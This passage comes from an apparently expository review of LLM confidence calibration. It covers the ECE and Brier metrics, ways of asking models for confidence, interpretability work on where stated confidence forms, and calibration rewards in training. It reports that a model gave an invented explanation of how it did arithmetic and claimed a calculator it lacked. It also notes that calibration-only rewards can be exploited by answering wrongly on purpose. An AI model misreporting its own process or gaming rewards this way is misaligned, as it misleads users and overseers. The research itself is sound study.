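*Reliability* is the squared gap between confidence and accuracy, averaged over the bins, so a low value is good despite the name. *Resolution* is how widely the bins' accuracies spread around the overall accuracy. *Uncertainty* is overall accuracy × (1 − overall accuracy), which is 0.21 for both models in the example. Model A's score is 0 − 0 + 0.21 = 0.21. Model B's is 0.17 − 0.21 + 0.21 = 0.17, because its perfect sorting slightly outweighs its poor calibration.

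*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) reports the same contrast in small Qwen2.5 models, which answered 28% of 842 questions correctly. Recalibrated stated confidence had an ECE of 0.037, compared with 0.070 for a second signal, how often ten sampled answers agreed. But the agreement signal had twice the resolution and a better Brier score (0.147 against 0.171). Stated confidence had looked well calibrated mainly because it stayed close to the models' average accuracy, much like Model A's.

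### Bins, refusals and marking

The ECE depends on how the researcher draws the bins. Merging bins never raises it, and lowers it when gaps in opposite directions cancel. Putting all of Model B's answers in one bin would lower its ECE from 0.26 to 0.19, the same as its overconfidence. Narrow bins hold few answers each, so chance affects their gaps more. If a bin holds ten answers, each with a 70% chance of being right, a model that states 70% confidence will still show an average gap of about 11 points by chance.

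Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, measured how the choice of bins changes the expected calibration error (ECE) for GPT-5.2's answers to MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. For the same answers and stated confidences, the ECE was 0.082 with ten bins of equal width, 0.102 with twenty, and 0.051 with ten bins that each held the same number of answers. The estimates varied this much because the models mostly stated a few round numbers, such as 90, 95 and 100, so a small shift in a boundary could move a large share of the answers into another bin. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, put answers with a stated confidence of exactly 100% in their own bin, so that claims of certainty are not grouped with claims of 92%.

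Comparisons between values are more reliable than single values if the binning stays the same. Dai and Wang found the same ranking of confidence scales with 10, 15 and 20 bins. *Beyond the Final Layer* reports results for between 5 and 25 bins, and calibration was worse in other languages than in English at every setting.

How refusals are scored can matter as much as how answers are binned. If Model B had declined to answer the three questions it got wrong, and the researcher had left them out, its Brier score would have fallen from 0.17 to 0.0025. ffrench-Constant and colleagues argue that leaving refusals out would make the models that refuse most often on hard questions look better than they are, so they treat a refusal, or a reply they can't parse, as a random guess at 25% confidence. On four-option questions, that would give Model B an expected score of about 0.06. However, many of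 the refusals in their test had little to do with uncertainty. Most came on questions about the exact wording of well-known texts, and most of those were because of copyright.

All of these measures also assume that the answers were marked correctly. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) first marked trivia answers by exact match with a key, then audited the results. The audit restored correct answers that had been marked wrong and removed one disputed question about the origin of French fries. Measured accuracy rose from 86% to 90.9% for DeepSeek Flash and from 88% to 91.9% for Claude Sonnet 5. If DeepSeek Flash had always stated 90% confidence, it would have appeared overconfident by four points before the audit and underconfident by about one point after it.

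### Ways of asking for confidence

Researchers most often ask for a percentage in the same reply as the answer. *Confidence Bench* prompts the model for a whole number from 0 to 100 and tells it that 50 means a coin flip and 25 a random guess among the four options. The order matters in principle, because a number given before the answer can't be based on the finished answer. *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026) therefore numbers the fields of the reply so that the judgement and its justification come before the confidence. Some researchers ask for confidence alone, as in one *LLM Microscope* (2025) prompt that has the model rate its ability to answer a question without answering it.

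Others ask for the number in a separate turn, once the answer is in the conversation. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) found that ChatGPT was better calibrated on trivia when it gave the answer and the number together (ECE 0.068) than when it gave the number in a second turn (0.131). *Combining Confidence Elicitation and Sample-based Methods for Uncertainty Quantification in Misinformation Mitigation* (2024) found the opposite when models rated the truth of statements, so neither method is better in general. A separate turn also lets the researcher change who appears to have given the answer. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) showed six open models identical answers, labelled either as the model's own or as the user's. The stated percentage was 18 points higher on average when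 the answer was labelled as the model's own.

With labelled classes, the model chooses from a fixed list instead of giving a number. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) uses ten classes from "No chance" to "Almost certain", each covering a tenth of the probability range. If the labels have no stated range, the researcher has to assign numbers to them before calculating an ECE or a Brier score. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues space seven labels evenly between 0 and 1, while Tian and colleagues tried both the values people gave the labels in a survey and the model's measured accuracy with each label. Labels can keep answers from clustering on round numbers. In one of Kumaran's tests, Gemma 4 31B gave a confidence of 100 more than 98% of the time, so he used the labels instead. A shorter numerical scale may also help, since all six of Dai and Wang's main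 models had a lower ECE on a 0 to 20 scale than on a 0 to 100 scale.

On multiple-choice questions, a researcher can ask the model for a probability for every option. These probabilities don't always add up to 100%, so Michael and colleagues divide each by the total. If a model gives four options 90%, 30%, 20% and 10%, the total is 150% and its confidence in the first becomes 60%. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues ask about each option separately and score all four ratings, including those for the wrong options. A model that gives every option 90% has an ECE of 0.65 by this method, because only one in four options is correct. That figure isn't comparable with an ECE calculated only on the answers a model chose.

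Tian and colleagues also asked models for several guesses, each with a probability, and kept the one with the highest probability. On science questions, ChatGPT's expected calibration error fell from 0.234 with one guess to 0.065 with four.

These formats may not measure the same thing. Ghosh and colleagues asked their small models for a percentage, for one of five labels, and for a decision to answer or pass. A right answer earned one point, a wrong answer lost two, and a pass scored zero. The rank correlations between the three formats were 0.13, −0.07 and 0.25, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Under those scoring rules, answering has a higher expected score than passing when the chance of being right is above two-thirds, but the models passed on 27% of the questions for which they had stated a confidence of 90% or more.

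### Asking for a number and acting on it

Asking a model for its confidence helps assess its answer but does not by itself improve it. Chatterjee (2026), in *Darmok*, tested this by running 463 cryptic crossword clues with and without the confidence fields in the prompt. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the same answer both ways at least 98.4% of the time, compared with 99.7% when he repeated a prompt unchanged. Claude Fable 5 did so at least 95.9% of the time, compared with 96.7% for a repeated prompt. Both models got slightly more clues right without the request, but the differences were small enough to be chance.

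Model B's confidence ratings are more useful than Model A's when a person or program acts on them. A user who checked every answer that Model B rated below 90% would check three answers and find all three errors. With Model A, the user would have to check all ten answers or none. *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* applies the same idea to marking students' work, using a small, cheap model's confidence to decide which cases to send to a larger one.

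Darmok also uses stated confidence to filter answers, with a different threshold for each model. It ignores an answer from Claude Fable 5 if its stated confidence is below 85, because that model's accuracy dropped steeply at lower values. The threshold of 50 for Gemini 3.1 Pro had almost no effect, since 99.8% of that model's ratings in daily use were 90 or higher. Nearly all of those answers were right, but the wrong ones were hard to identify from their ratings. When Chatterjee gave Gemini extra time on clues where it had run past the 90-second limit, only 38% of the answers that took between 90 and 180 seconds were right, though their median stated confidence was 99. He kept the time limit, which screened out these slow answers that the confidence threshold could not catch.

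## Where a confidence statement comes from inside the model

When a model says it is 90% sure, it may only be imitating how people express confidence, or reporting an internal estimate of whether its answer is right. The figure looks the same either way, so researchers have compared it with the values the model computes internally, and have changed those values to see whether the figure changes too.

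### The P(True) test

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, looked for an internal estimate in models of up to 52 billion parameters that Anthropic had pretrained but not turned into assistants. They had a model answer a question, then showed it the question again with its proposed answer and asked whether the answer was (A) True or (B) False. The probability the model assigned to "(A)" is called P(True). It is a token probability, so it does not appear in the reply.

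With no examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and mostly lay near 50%. With 20 worked examples it became reasonably well calibrated, though the examples improved its AUROC (how well it ranked right answers above wrong ones) less. Answers with a P(True) above 50% were far more likely to be right than answers in general, and this advantage grew with model size. Showing the model several other answers it had generated to the same question also helped, though less with code and maths word problems.

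The researchers then trained models to predict, from the question alone, whether they would get it right, a prediction called P(IK), for "I know". For each trivia question they sampled 30 answers, and they trained an extra output on the share that were correct. This predictor reached an AUROC of 0.86 on new trivia questions. Without training on other tasks, it scored 0.93 on arithmetic but 0.61 on a story-completion task, where its values were uniformly low. P(IK) also changed with evidence in the prompt. On a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, it rose from 18% to 78% when the prompt included a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame.

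P(True) and P(IK) show that a model can carry usable information about its own correctness. But researchers had to extract that information from probabilities or train an output for it, and a model that writes "95%" may not be using it. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that assistant models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, when simply asked for a percentage, mostly state one close to the maximum whether they are right or wrong. The spread of their token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones much better than the stated percentages did.

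### When Gemma forms its confidence

Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, traced stated confidence through Gemma 3 27B, an open model made by their employer, Google DeepMind. At each token's position, Gemma computes a long list of numbers, called activations, which each of its 62 layers updates. A mechanism called attention brings in information from earlier positions but not later ones.

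The prompt contained a trivia question, Gemma's earlier answer, and a line break. Next were instructions to choose one of ten labels, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", followed by the word "Confidence" and a colon. Gemma might assess the answer only at that final colon, when it has to produce a label, or it might do so right after processing the answer and store the result. The line break helps distinguish these possibilities because it comes before any mention of confidence, so nothing Gemma computes there can be a response to the request.

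The first experiment was *steering*. The researchers averaged Gemma's activations over answers it had rated highly and over answers it had rated low, then subtracted the second average from the first to get a direction in activation space. Gemma's stated confidence rose when they added this direction at the line break and fell when they subtracted it, most strongly in layers 21 to 25. Steering had no effect at the next token, and at the final colon it worked best in layers 30 to 35. The effect at the line break suggests that Gemma computes something about its confidence before it reaches the request.

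The *patching* experiment made the answer unreadable by replacing its input values with averages from other questions. Stated confidence then fell to the lowest label for answers that Gemma had originally rated highly. Next, the original activations were restored at a single position. Restoring them at the line break brought back part of the confidence, most of all at layer 25. Restoring them at the next token brought back almost none. The activations at the line break therefore hold enough information to rebuild some of the rating without the answer.

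The researchers used *noising* to test whether Gemma needs that information. They left the answer intact and replaced the activations at the line break with an average over 50 high-confidence and 50 low-confidence cases. This partly disrupted the ratings, so Gemma uses the information stored there but also has other ways to reach a rating.

The researchers also swapped line-break activations between questions to test a simpler explanation that these results leave open, that the line break stores only a copy of the answer's content and Gemma works out its confidence from that copy later. When they moved the activations from a low-confidence case into a high-confidence one, the stated confidence fell, although the question and answer had not changed. The opposite swap raised it. Swaps between two cases with similar confidence caused only a smaller, general disturbance. If the line break held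 only a copy of the answer, the swaps would not have shifted the rating towards the other question's rating.

Finally, they blocked attention between specific positions. Blocking the final colon's attention to the question and answer changed about 10% of the ratings, no more than blocking its attention to an irrelevant token, so Gemma does not reassess the answer when asked. With a shorter prompt that asked for a digit from 0 to 9, blocking the colon's attention to the line break changed about 21%. Blocking the line break's attention to the answer changed about 20%, and did so in earlier layers. That order suggests that Gemma assesses the answer, stores the assessment at the line break and retrieves it for the rating. However, most ratings stayed the same in each test, and with the longer prompt, blocking the colon's attention to the line break made no difference. Kumaran and colleagues suspect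 that the information had reached the colon through the hundred or so instruction tokens in between. They regard the stored assessment as the main source of stated confidence but allow that there are others.

In these experiments, a new prompt contained Gemma's earlier answer, so the assessment forms when the model processes a finished answer. It would form the same way if someone else had written the answer and the prompt attributed it to Gemma.

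The stored assessment also contains information beyond token probabilities. Six measures based on the probabilities of the answer's tokens explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, and the activations at the line break explained a further 38%. Steering, patching and noising had no effect at the position just before the answer, where Gemma computes the probabilities for the answer's first token. Despite the additional information, stated confidence predicted correctness less well than the answer's average token probability did (AUROC 0.71 against 0.75).

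The line break had the same role when Gemma gave a number instead of a label, and when the questions came from mathematics or MMLU. It also had this role in Qwen2.5-7B. The pattern was similar in Magistral Small, a reasoning model, except that noising the line break had little effect, apparently because the reasoning text carried the same information in many places.

### Being right and standing by an answer

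If stated confidence contains information that token probabilities lack but is no more accurate, that information must be about something other than correctness. A clue came from *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, which tested whether models act on their confidence. GPT-4o answered 63.7% of 1,000 four-option questions correctly when it had to choose an answer. When given a fifth option to decline, it declined 56.6% of the questions and answered 69.1% of the rest correctly. Its token probabilities from the first round predicted which questions it would decline far better than the questions' difficulty did.

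To show that confidence causes the choice to answer or decline, the researchers steered Gemma 3 27B towards low or high confidence. It declined 66.5% of questions at the strongest low-confidence setting and 7.0% at the strongest high-confidence setting. Between those two settings, the number of questions it answered nearly tripled, but its accuracy on them fell only from 59.2% to 53.7%. Gemma acted on the confidence signal, but the signal was a poor guide to which questions it should have declined.

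In all four models the researchers analysed, stated confidence also helped to predict which questions the model would decline, even after they accounted for token probabilities. But it was worse than token probabilities at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

Kumaran examined this mismatch in June 2026 with a two-stage test. A model first answered a question and, in a separate step, stated its confidence, with no hint of the second stage. Kumaran then showed the model its answer again and had it choose between committing to the answer, which a user would supposedly see, and abstaining, in which case the user would see "I don't know". This let Kumaran compare how well the earlier confidence predicted whether the answer was right and whether the model would commit to it.

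He ran four models without reasoning, including GPT-4o and Gemma 4 31B, on two sets of multiple-choice questions. Stated confidence, given as labels, predicted correctness with AUROCs between 0.53 and 0.65, and token probabilities calibrated on separate questions predicted it with AUROCs between 0.62 and 0.80. Stated confidence predicted the later choice better than it predicted correctness in all eight combinations of model and question set, with AUROCs higher by 0.05 to 0.26. Token probabilities predicted the two outcomes about equally well in most combinations.

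This gap could arise even if stated confidence were purely an estimate of correctness. Suppose a model imperfectly estimates its chance of being right and withholds every answer it puts below 70%. Its confidence would then predict its choices perfectly but its correctness only roughly. Kumaran therefore used regression to remove the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could account for. The remainder still predicted the choice to commit (median AUROC 0.64) but predicted correctness no better than chance (0.49). When he instead removed the part of token probabilities that stated confidence could account for, the remainder predicted both correctness (0.69) and the choice to commit (0.63).

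He concludes that stated confidence reflects readiness to commit more than it reflects correctness. But the residual analysis does not establish that the two are separate quantities inside the model, because the remainder could also consist of errors in a genuine estimate of correctness. If a model wrongly judges an answer to be sound, that mistake will raise both its stated confidence and its willingness to commit without making the answer any more likely to be right. Under either reading, a high number mainly indicates to a user that the model will stick to its answer.

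Gemma 4's activations fit this conclusion. Kumaran trained a *linear probe*, a classifier that takes a weighted sum of activations, on the position just after the answer, before Gemma had seen the choice between committing and abstaining. The probe predicted that choice with an AUROC of 0.94, while a second probe, trained to predict correctness, reached only 0.66. Probes at the end of the question, before Gemma had answered, reached 0.68 for the choice and 0.53 for correctness, so most of the information about the choice appeared along with the answer. Steering Gemma 4 along the part of the stated-confidence direction not shared with the token-probability direction also changed how often it abstained. This causal test covers only Gemma 4, because in Gemma 3 the two directions were too similar to separate.

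The gap also appeared in 15 of 16 combinations of reasoning models and question sets. Token probabilities are a weaker standard of comparison for these models, because the reasoning settles much of the uncertainty before the model answers. In four of the seven combinations where Kumaran had both measures, stated confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than token probabilities did.

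The March and June results are compatible. The March experiments show that stated confidence comes from an assessment the model forms when it has processed an answer, and that token probabilities account for only part of that assessment. They do not show that the rest of the assessment is about correctness. The June results suggest that much of it is about whether the model will keep its answer. An assessment can therefore cause the stated confidence and still be only weakly related to correctness. The strength of that relationship also depends on the task. Gemma 3's AUROC of 0.71 came from open trivia questions, whereas the June range of 0.53 to 0.65 came from multiple-choice questions, one set of which was built from a benchmark designed to be hard.

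### Separate directions for accuracy and confidence

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, asked why a model's stated confidence departs from its accuracy when the model holds information about both. They recorded activations from three small open models at the end of the prompt, before the model wrote anything. From these activations, one probe predicted how often Qwen2.5-7B would get a question right over 50 attempts. Another predicted the confidence it would state when asked to rate its chances without solving the problem. On new questions, the first probe explained 55% of the variation in accuracy, and the second explained 85% of the variation in stated confidence.

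Each probe corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions agree, with 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions. For the accuracy and confidence directions, it stayed below 0.04 in every layer. When the researchers removed the ten directions that best predicted accuracy, the confidence probe kept 96% to 99% of its explanatory power. So the values that determine the stated number are almost entirely different from those that best predict success. The two were still somewhat related, since combinations of them showed correlations of roughly 0.2 to 0.4.

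They then steered each model so that its stated confidence, on a scale from 0 to 100, would match its estimated chance of answering correctly. For each question, they estimated that chance with the accuracy probe and shifted the model's activations along the confidence direction by the amount that would usually produce that number. This reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) of all three models on competition mathematics problems.

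| Model | ECE without steering | ECE with steering |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14.9 | 3.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 35.1 | 3.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.0 | 10.7 |

Miao and Ungar call poor calibration "a readout failure, not a knowledge deficit". Their results support calling it a readout failure in these models, because the models contained the information but their stated confidence did not follow it. However, the researchers trained a probe to find that information using questions whose answers they knew, then steered the model to state the probe's estimate. This shows that an outsider can read the signal and make the model report it, but not that the model could have read the signal itself. The models had only 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the method averaged 50 ratings per question.

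The wording of the prompt also affected how closely the model's confidence and accuracy directions aligned. When the prompt asked only for a rating, the direction separating high from low confidence and the direction separating high from low accuracy had a similarity of up to 0.26. When the prompt asked the model to rate its confidence and then solve the problem, the similarity fell as low as −0.63. Miao and Ungar attribute this to interference from reasoning. But the rating came before the solution, so the written working cannot have caused the change, though the instruction to solve the problem might have.

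### Familiar names and invented explanations

A model sometimes expresses uncertainty without being asked, by declining to answer. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied how this works in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024. They broke its activity into *features*, patterns that tend to occur with a recognisable concept such as "Texas" or "a number ending in 5", and traced which features strengthened or suppressed others.

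Researchers asked a model which sport Michael Batkin plays. The model had no information about that name and replied that it could find no record of him. A group of "can't answer" features produced this reply, and they seem to be active by default whenever a user asks the assistant something. When the question was about Michael Jordan, "known entity" and "known answer" features suppressed the "can't answer" features, and the model answered "Basketball". When the researchers artificially activated the "known" features for Batkin, the model named a sport apparently at random, sometimes chess.

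The same mechanism can explain a confident error. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one on image recognition that he did not write. Presumably because his name was familiar, some of the "known entity" features were active, and they weakened the features that would have led the model to decline. When the researchers suppressed the "known entity" features strongly enough, the model declined. A model can therefore answer confidently because it recognises the subject of a question, even when it lacks the particular fact requested.

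Lindsey and colleagues also asked the model for 36 + 59. One path inside the model estimated the rough size of the sum, another computed the last digit, 5, and the two combined to give 95. When asked how it had got the answer, the model described the method taught in school: adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. That method works, but the researchers found no sign that the model had used it. They argue that a model learns to calculate and to explain calculations through different processes, since its explanations imitate those in its training text. In another test, the model claimed to have used a calculator to find a cosine, although it had none.

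These are selected examples from one model. The method gave the researchers satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and it works on a simplified replacement for parts of the model. Some interventions had to be much stronger than the activity they imitated, and activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan. There is good evidence that such features influence whether the model answers, but they are probably only part of the mechanism.

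### What "no access to its own reliability" gets right and wrong

Sceptics often argue that a language model has no access to its own reliability. The arithmetic example supports this claim for a model's explanations. A model's account of how it reached an answer can be fluent and mathematically correct but wrong about the process it used, so the account is weak evidence that the process was reliable.

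A model has no hidden record of which answers are correct. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, a probe of Gemma 3's activations just before it answered predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.59, where 0.5 is chance. This was slightly worse than the model's calibrated token probabilities, at 0.62. After the researchers controlled for token probabilities and stated confidence, the probe's remaining information about correctness did not help predict when Gemma would decline to answer (0.51).

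A model may predict its own success well with little self-knowledge, because some questions are hard for every model. Kadavath and colleagues tested this with two models of the same design trained on different text. They compared each model's P(IK) on trivia questions that only one of the two could answer. The first model's P(IK) averaged 46% on questions that only it got right and 41% on questions that only the other got right. The second model's averages were 48% and 41%. These gaps were real but small, so P(IK) probably measured mostly how hard a question was in general, rather than what each model knew.

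A model's confidence statement is connected to its answer, and the sceptical claim goes too far when it denies this. Vandeventer and colleagues argue that a language model has no natural way to abstain, because a model trained to continue text does not decline by default. This describes pretraining well, but further training can change the default. Claude 3.5 Haiku, used as a bare text continuer, completed a sentence about Batkin's sport with "Pickleball". As an assistant, it declined, because further training had made declining its default for unfamiliar names. Gemma's stated confidence likewise depended on its assessment of the particular answer, and researchers could locate, erase and transplant that assessment. But the number a user sees may follow the model's readiness to commit more closely than its accuracy. Kumaran suggests, but has not tested, that post-training may be partly responsible,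 because it rewards a suitable tone and degree of caution without tying either closely to whether the answer is right.

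## How training shapes what a model says about its certainty

Neither pretraining nor the usual forms of post-training compare a model's stated confidence with how often the model is right. Researchers have begun to add this comparison to training, which greatly improves calibration on questions like those in the training set but helps less on other kinds.

### What pretraining calibrates

Pretraining does calibrate a model's token probabilities. The penalty for each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next, so a model keeps its average penalty low by matching its probabilities to the frequencies in the text. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give a short argument for this. Suppose that a group of texts makes up a share P of the training data, and that the model gives the group a total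 probability of Q. Multiply the model's probabilities for that group by a factor s, then rescale all the probabilities so that they add up to 1. The average penalty changes by

log(sQ + 1 − Q) − P log s

At s = 1, the slope of this expression is Q − P. If the model gives 80% to a group that makes up 70% of the text, the slope is 0.1, so a slightly smaller s lowers the penalty. Training that keeps lowering the penalty will therefore tend to close the gap between Q and P. Kalai and colleagues apply the argument to texts to which a model assigns more than a certain probability.

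Stated confidence isn't corrected in this way because, as Vandeventer and colleagues point out, a model learns it from how people express theirs. A model could perfectly predict statements such as "I'm 95% sure" in people's writing and still be wrong half the time when it makes such a statement itself.

Calibrated token probabilities don't prevent false answers. Kalai and colleagues argue that for facts with no pattern behind them, such as birthdays, a model that matches the frequencies in its training text will sometimes give wrong answers. It has learned that a date belongs there, but it spreads its probability over many dates. To avoid these errors, it would have to answer "I don't know" more often than that phrase appears in the text, which would make it worse at predicting the text. Losing some of this calibration after pretraining can therefore help the user.

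### Preference training and confident wording

The best-known evidence that post-training changes calibration is a pair of charts from OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4, both reprinted by Kalai and colleagues. The charts compare the probability GPT-4 gave to each answer letter on multiple-choice questions with how often that letter was right. One shows that the pretrained model was well calibrated. The other shows that it was much less so after reinforcement learning, a form of training in which the model generates replies, receives a score for each, and becomes more likely to produce the kinds that score well.

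The GPT-4 charts show token probabilities rather than stated confidence, though they are often cited as proof that assistants misstate their confidence. Tian and colleagues found in 2023 that the confidence stated by models trained on human preferences was better calibrated than the same models' token probabilities.

In a common form of preference training, the developer trains a *reward model* to predict which of two replies people would prefer, then uses it to score the assistant's replies during reinforcement learning. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024), Leng and colleagues found that reward models gave higher scores to replies that stated high confidence, whatever the quality of the answer. If "95%" scores higher than "60%" whether the answer is right or wrong, the assistant will learn to say "95%".

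Researchers tried two ways to improve calibration during training. One added explicit confidence scores to the reward model's training data, so that rewards would reflect whether a reply's stated confidence matched its quality. The other kept the reward model unchanged and adjusted each reward according to how far it was above or below a running average of earlier rewards. Both methods reduced calibration error, and the assistants performed about as well as with standard training.

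The reward models' bias may come from the human raters whose choices they are trained on. The 2025 survey *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* repeats a claim from earlier work that raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and that reward models learn this preference. This is plausible, but the bias could also arise if raters had no such preference. If the better replies in the training data also tended to sound surer, a reward model could learn to treat confident wording as a sign of quality and reward it even in poor answers.

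### Grading that rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues offer another explanation for confident errors, based on how tests are scored rather than on a preference for confident prose. Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". If an answer has a probability *p* of being right, its expected score is *p*, while declining scores 0, so guessing is better whenever there is any chance of being right. Students have the same reason to fill in every blank on an exam marked this way.

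A penalty for wrong answers changes the calculation. Suppose a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, where *t* is a threshold between 0 and 1, and "I don't know" still scores 0. The expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is positive exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. With a threshold of 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points, and the expected score becomes 4p − 3. (The 2025 paper lists this penalty as 2, which is a slip.)

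| Chance of being right | Expected score, no penalty | Expected score, 3-point penalty | Score for "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.60 | −0.60 | 0 |
| 40% | 0.40 | −1.40 | 0 |

Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade replies on a ten-point scale. Under its instructions, a reply that doesn't help the user should get a 3 or 4, which could include "I don't know", while a fair reply with factual errors should get a 5 or 6.

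The same researchers developed the argument in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a *Nature* article that compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, and declined 2.6%. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined 63.2%. A ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini first, although it made nearly four times as many errors. If each correct answer earned one point and each error lost one, o4-mini would score −56 per 100 questions and GPT-5-mini −5. When both models were prompted to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini 20.2%, so GPT-5-mini knew at least as much as o4-mini, even though it had declined most questions without that prompt.

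Developers don't necessarily train on these benchmarks, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the scores still affect the models people use, because developers choose data, methods and finished models partly by them. A change that makes a model more cautious can therefore seem to make it worse. To illustrate this, the researchers gave four leading models a simple safeguard. Each model answered every SimpleQA question twice, judged whether its two answers agreed, and declined to answer if they did not.

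The safeguard reduced errors in all four models, but it also reduced accuracy. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 49% to 42% and Grok 4's from 49% to 36%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the safeguard. With a one-point penalty for errors, GPT-5's average score rose from 0.05 to 0.28 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.21, and the safeguard would have looked well worth adopting.

The researchers propose that benchmarks use an "open rubric", which means stating the scoring rule in the prompt. A model can then guess when wrong answers carry no penalty and hold back when the penalty is large. In their test, the models declined more often as the penalty rose, with one exception. But without the safeguard, all four scored below zero when the rule was equivalent to a 3-point or 9-point penalty, so each would have done better by declining every question. A negative score with a 3-point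 penalty means that fewer than 75% of a model's attempted answers were right, even though under that rule a question was worth answering only if the chance of being right was above 75%.

That result is good evidence of overconfidence in strong models, but the grading argument explains only part of it. The argument concerns whether a model answers or declines. A test that counts right answers ignores the model's stated confidence, so it doesn't reward saying "95%" rather than "60%", or getting the number right. If a model already tends to state high numbers, this kind of grading doesn't correct the tendency. Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge a practical limit of open rubrics, which is that users rarely say how serious an error would be for them.

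### A reward for the right number

The most direct remedy is to train a model on examples of well-chosen confidence. Lin, Hilton and Evans first demonstrated this in 2022, with GPT-3. They fine-tuned the model to state its confidence in a given answer, using its measured accuracy as the target, according to *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025). For instance, a model that gets 60% of a certain kind of question right should learn to say "60%" for those questions. ConfTuner (Li and colleagues, 2025) also uses fine-tuning, and *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* describes ConfTuner's training objective as similar to the Brier score. In principle, a proper score of this kind lets a developer train on whether each answer was right, without first measuring accuracy for every kind of question.

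Damani and colleagues use reinforcement learning instead. Developers of reasoning models usually reward an answer with 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, which treats a lucky guess the same as a well-founded answer. In *reinforcement learning with calibration rewards* (RLCR), the model also states a confidence *q* between 0 and 1, and the reward subtracts the squared error of that number:

reward = y − (q − y)²

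Here *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A right answer with 90% confidence scores 1 − 0.01 = 0.99, and a wrong answer with the same confidence scores −0.81.

Suppose the answer has a probability *p* of being right. The average value of *y* is then *p*, and the average squared error is (q − p)² + p(1 − p), as with the Brier score. The expected reward is therefore

p − (q − p)² − p(1 − p) = p² − (q − p)²

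The model again does best by stating q = p, which gives it an expected reward of p². Because p² grows with p, the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

An answer with a 70% chance of being right earns 0.49 on average if the model states 70% confidence, and 0.40 if it claims certainty. Switching to an answer with a 40% chance, and stating 40% confidence, earns only 0.16. When stated confidence matches the chance of being right, the average reward is the square of that chance, so the same gain in accuracy adds less on hard questions. Raising the chance from 80% to 90% adds 0.17, while raising it from 10% to 20% adds 0.03.

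Both parts of the reward are necessary. If the model were scored on squared error alone, it could get a perfect score by deliberately giving a wrong answer with 0% confidence. Damani and colleagues warn that earlier methods, which rewarded only calibration, could be exploited this way. With the combined reward, such an answer earns 0, which is less than the model would earn on average from an answer with some chance of being right and a stated confidence that matches that chance.

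Replacing the squared error with a different proper scoring rule can bring the problem back. The logarithmic score penalises a model by −log q after a right answer and −log(1 − q) after a wrong one, with no upper limit. An answer with a 50% chance of being right, stated at 50% confidence, would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average. The deliberately wrong answer would still earn 0, so the model would score higher by answering wrongly on purpose. Damani and colleagues prove that their result extends to proper rules with bounded penalties, provided that the reward for correctness is large enough.

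### What the calibration reward achieved

Damani and colleagues tested RLCR on the base version of Qwen2.5-7B. The main training set had 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of these paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so the model would often lack the evidence to answer. For each question, the model wrote its reasoning, its answer, an analysis of how uncertain the answer was, and its confidence in the answer.

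For comparison, they trained the same model with the usual reward for correctness alone. They also trained a separate model of the same size to judge that model's answers. The table gives results on new HotpotQA questions and averages over six other question sets covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense.

| Method | HotpotQA: accuracy | HotpotQA: ECE | HotpotQA: AUROC | Other sets: accuracy | Other sets: ECE | Other sets: AUROC |
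|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness reward, separate judge | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

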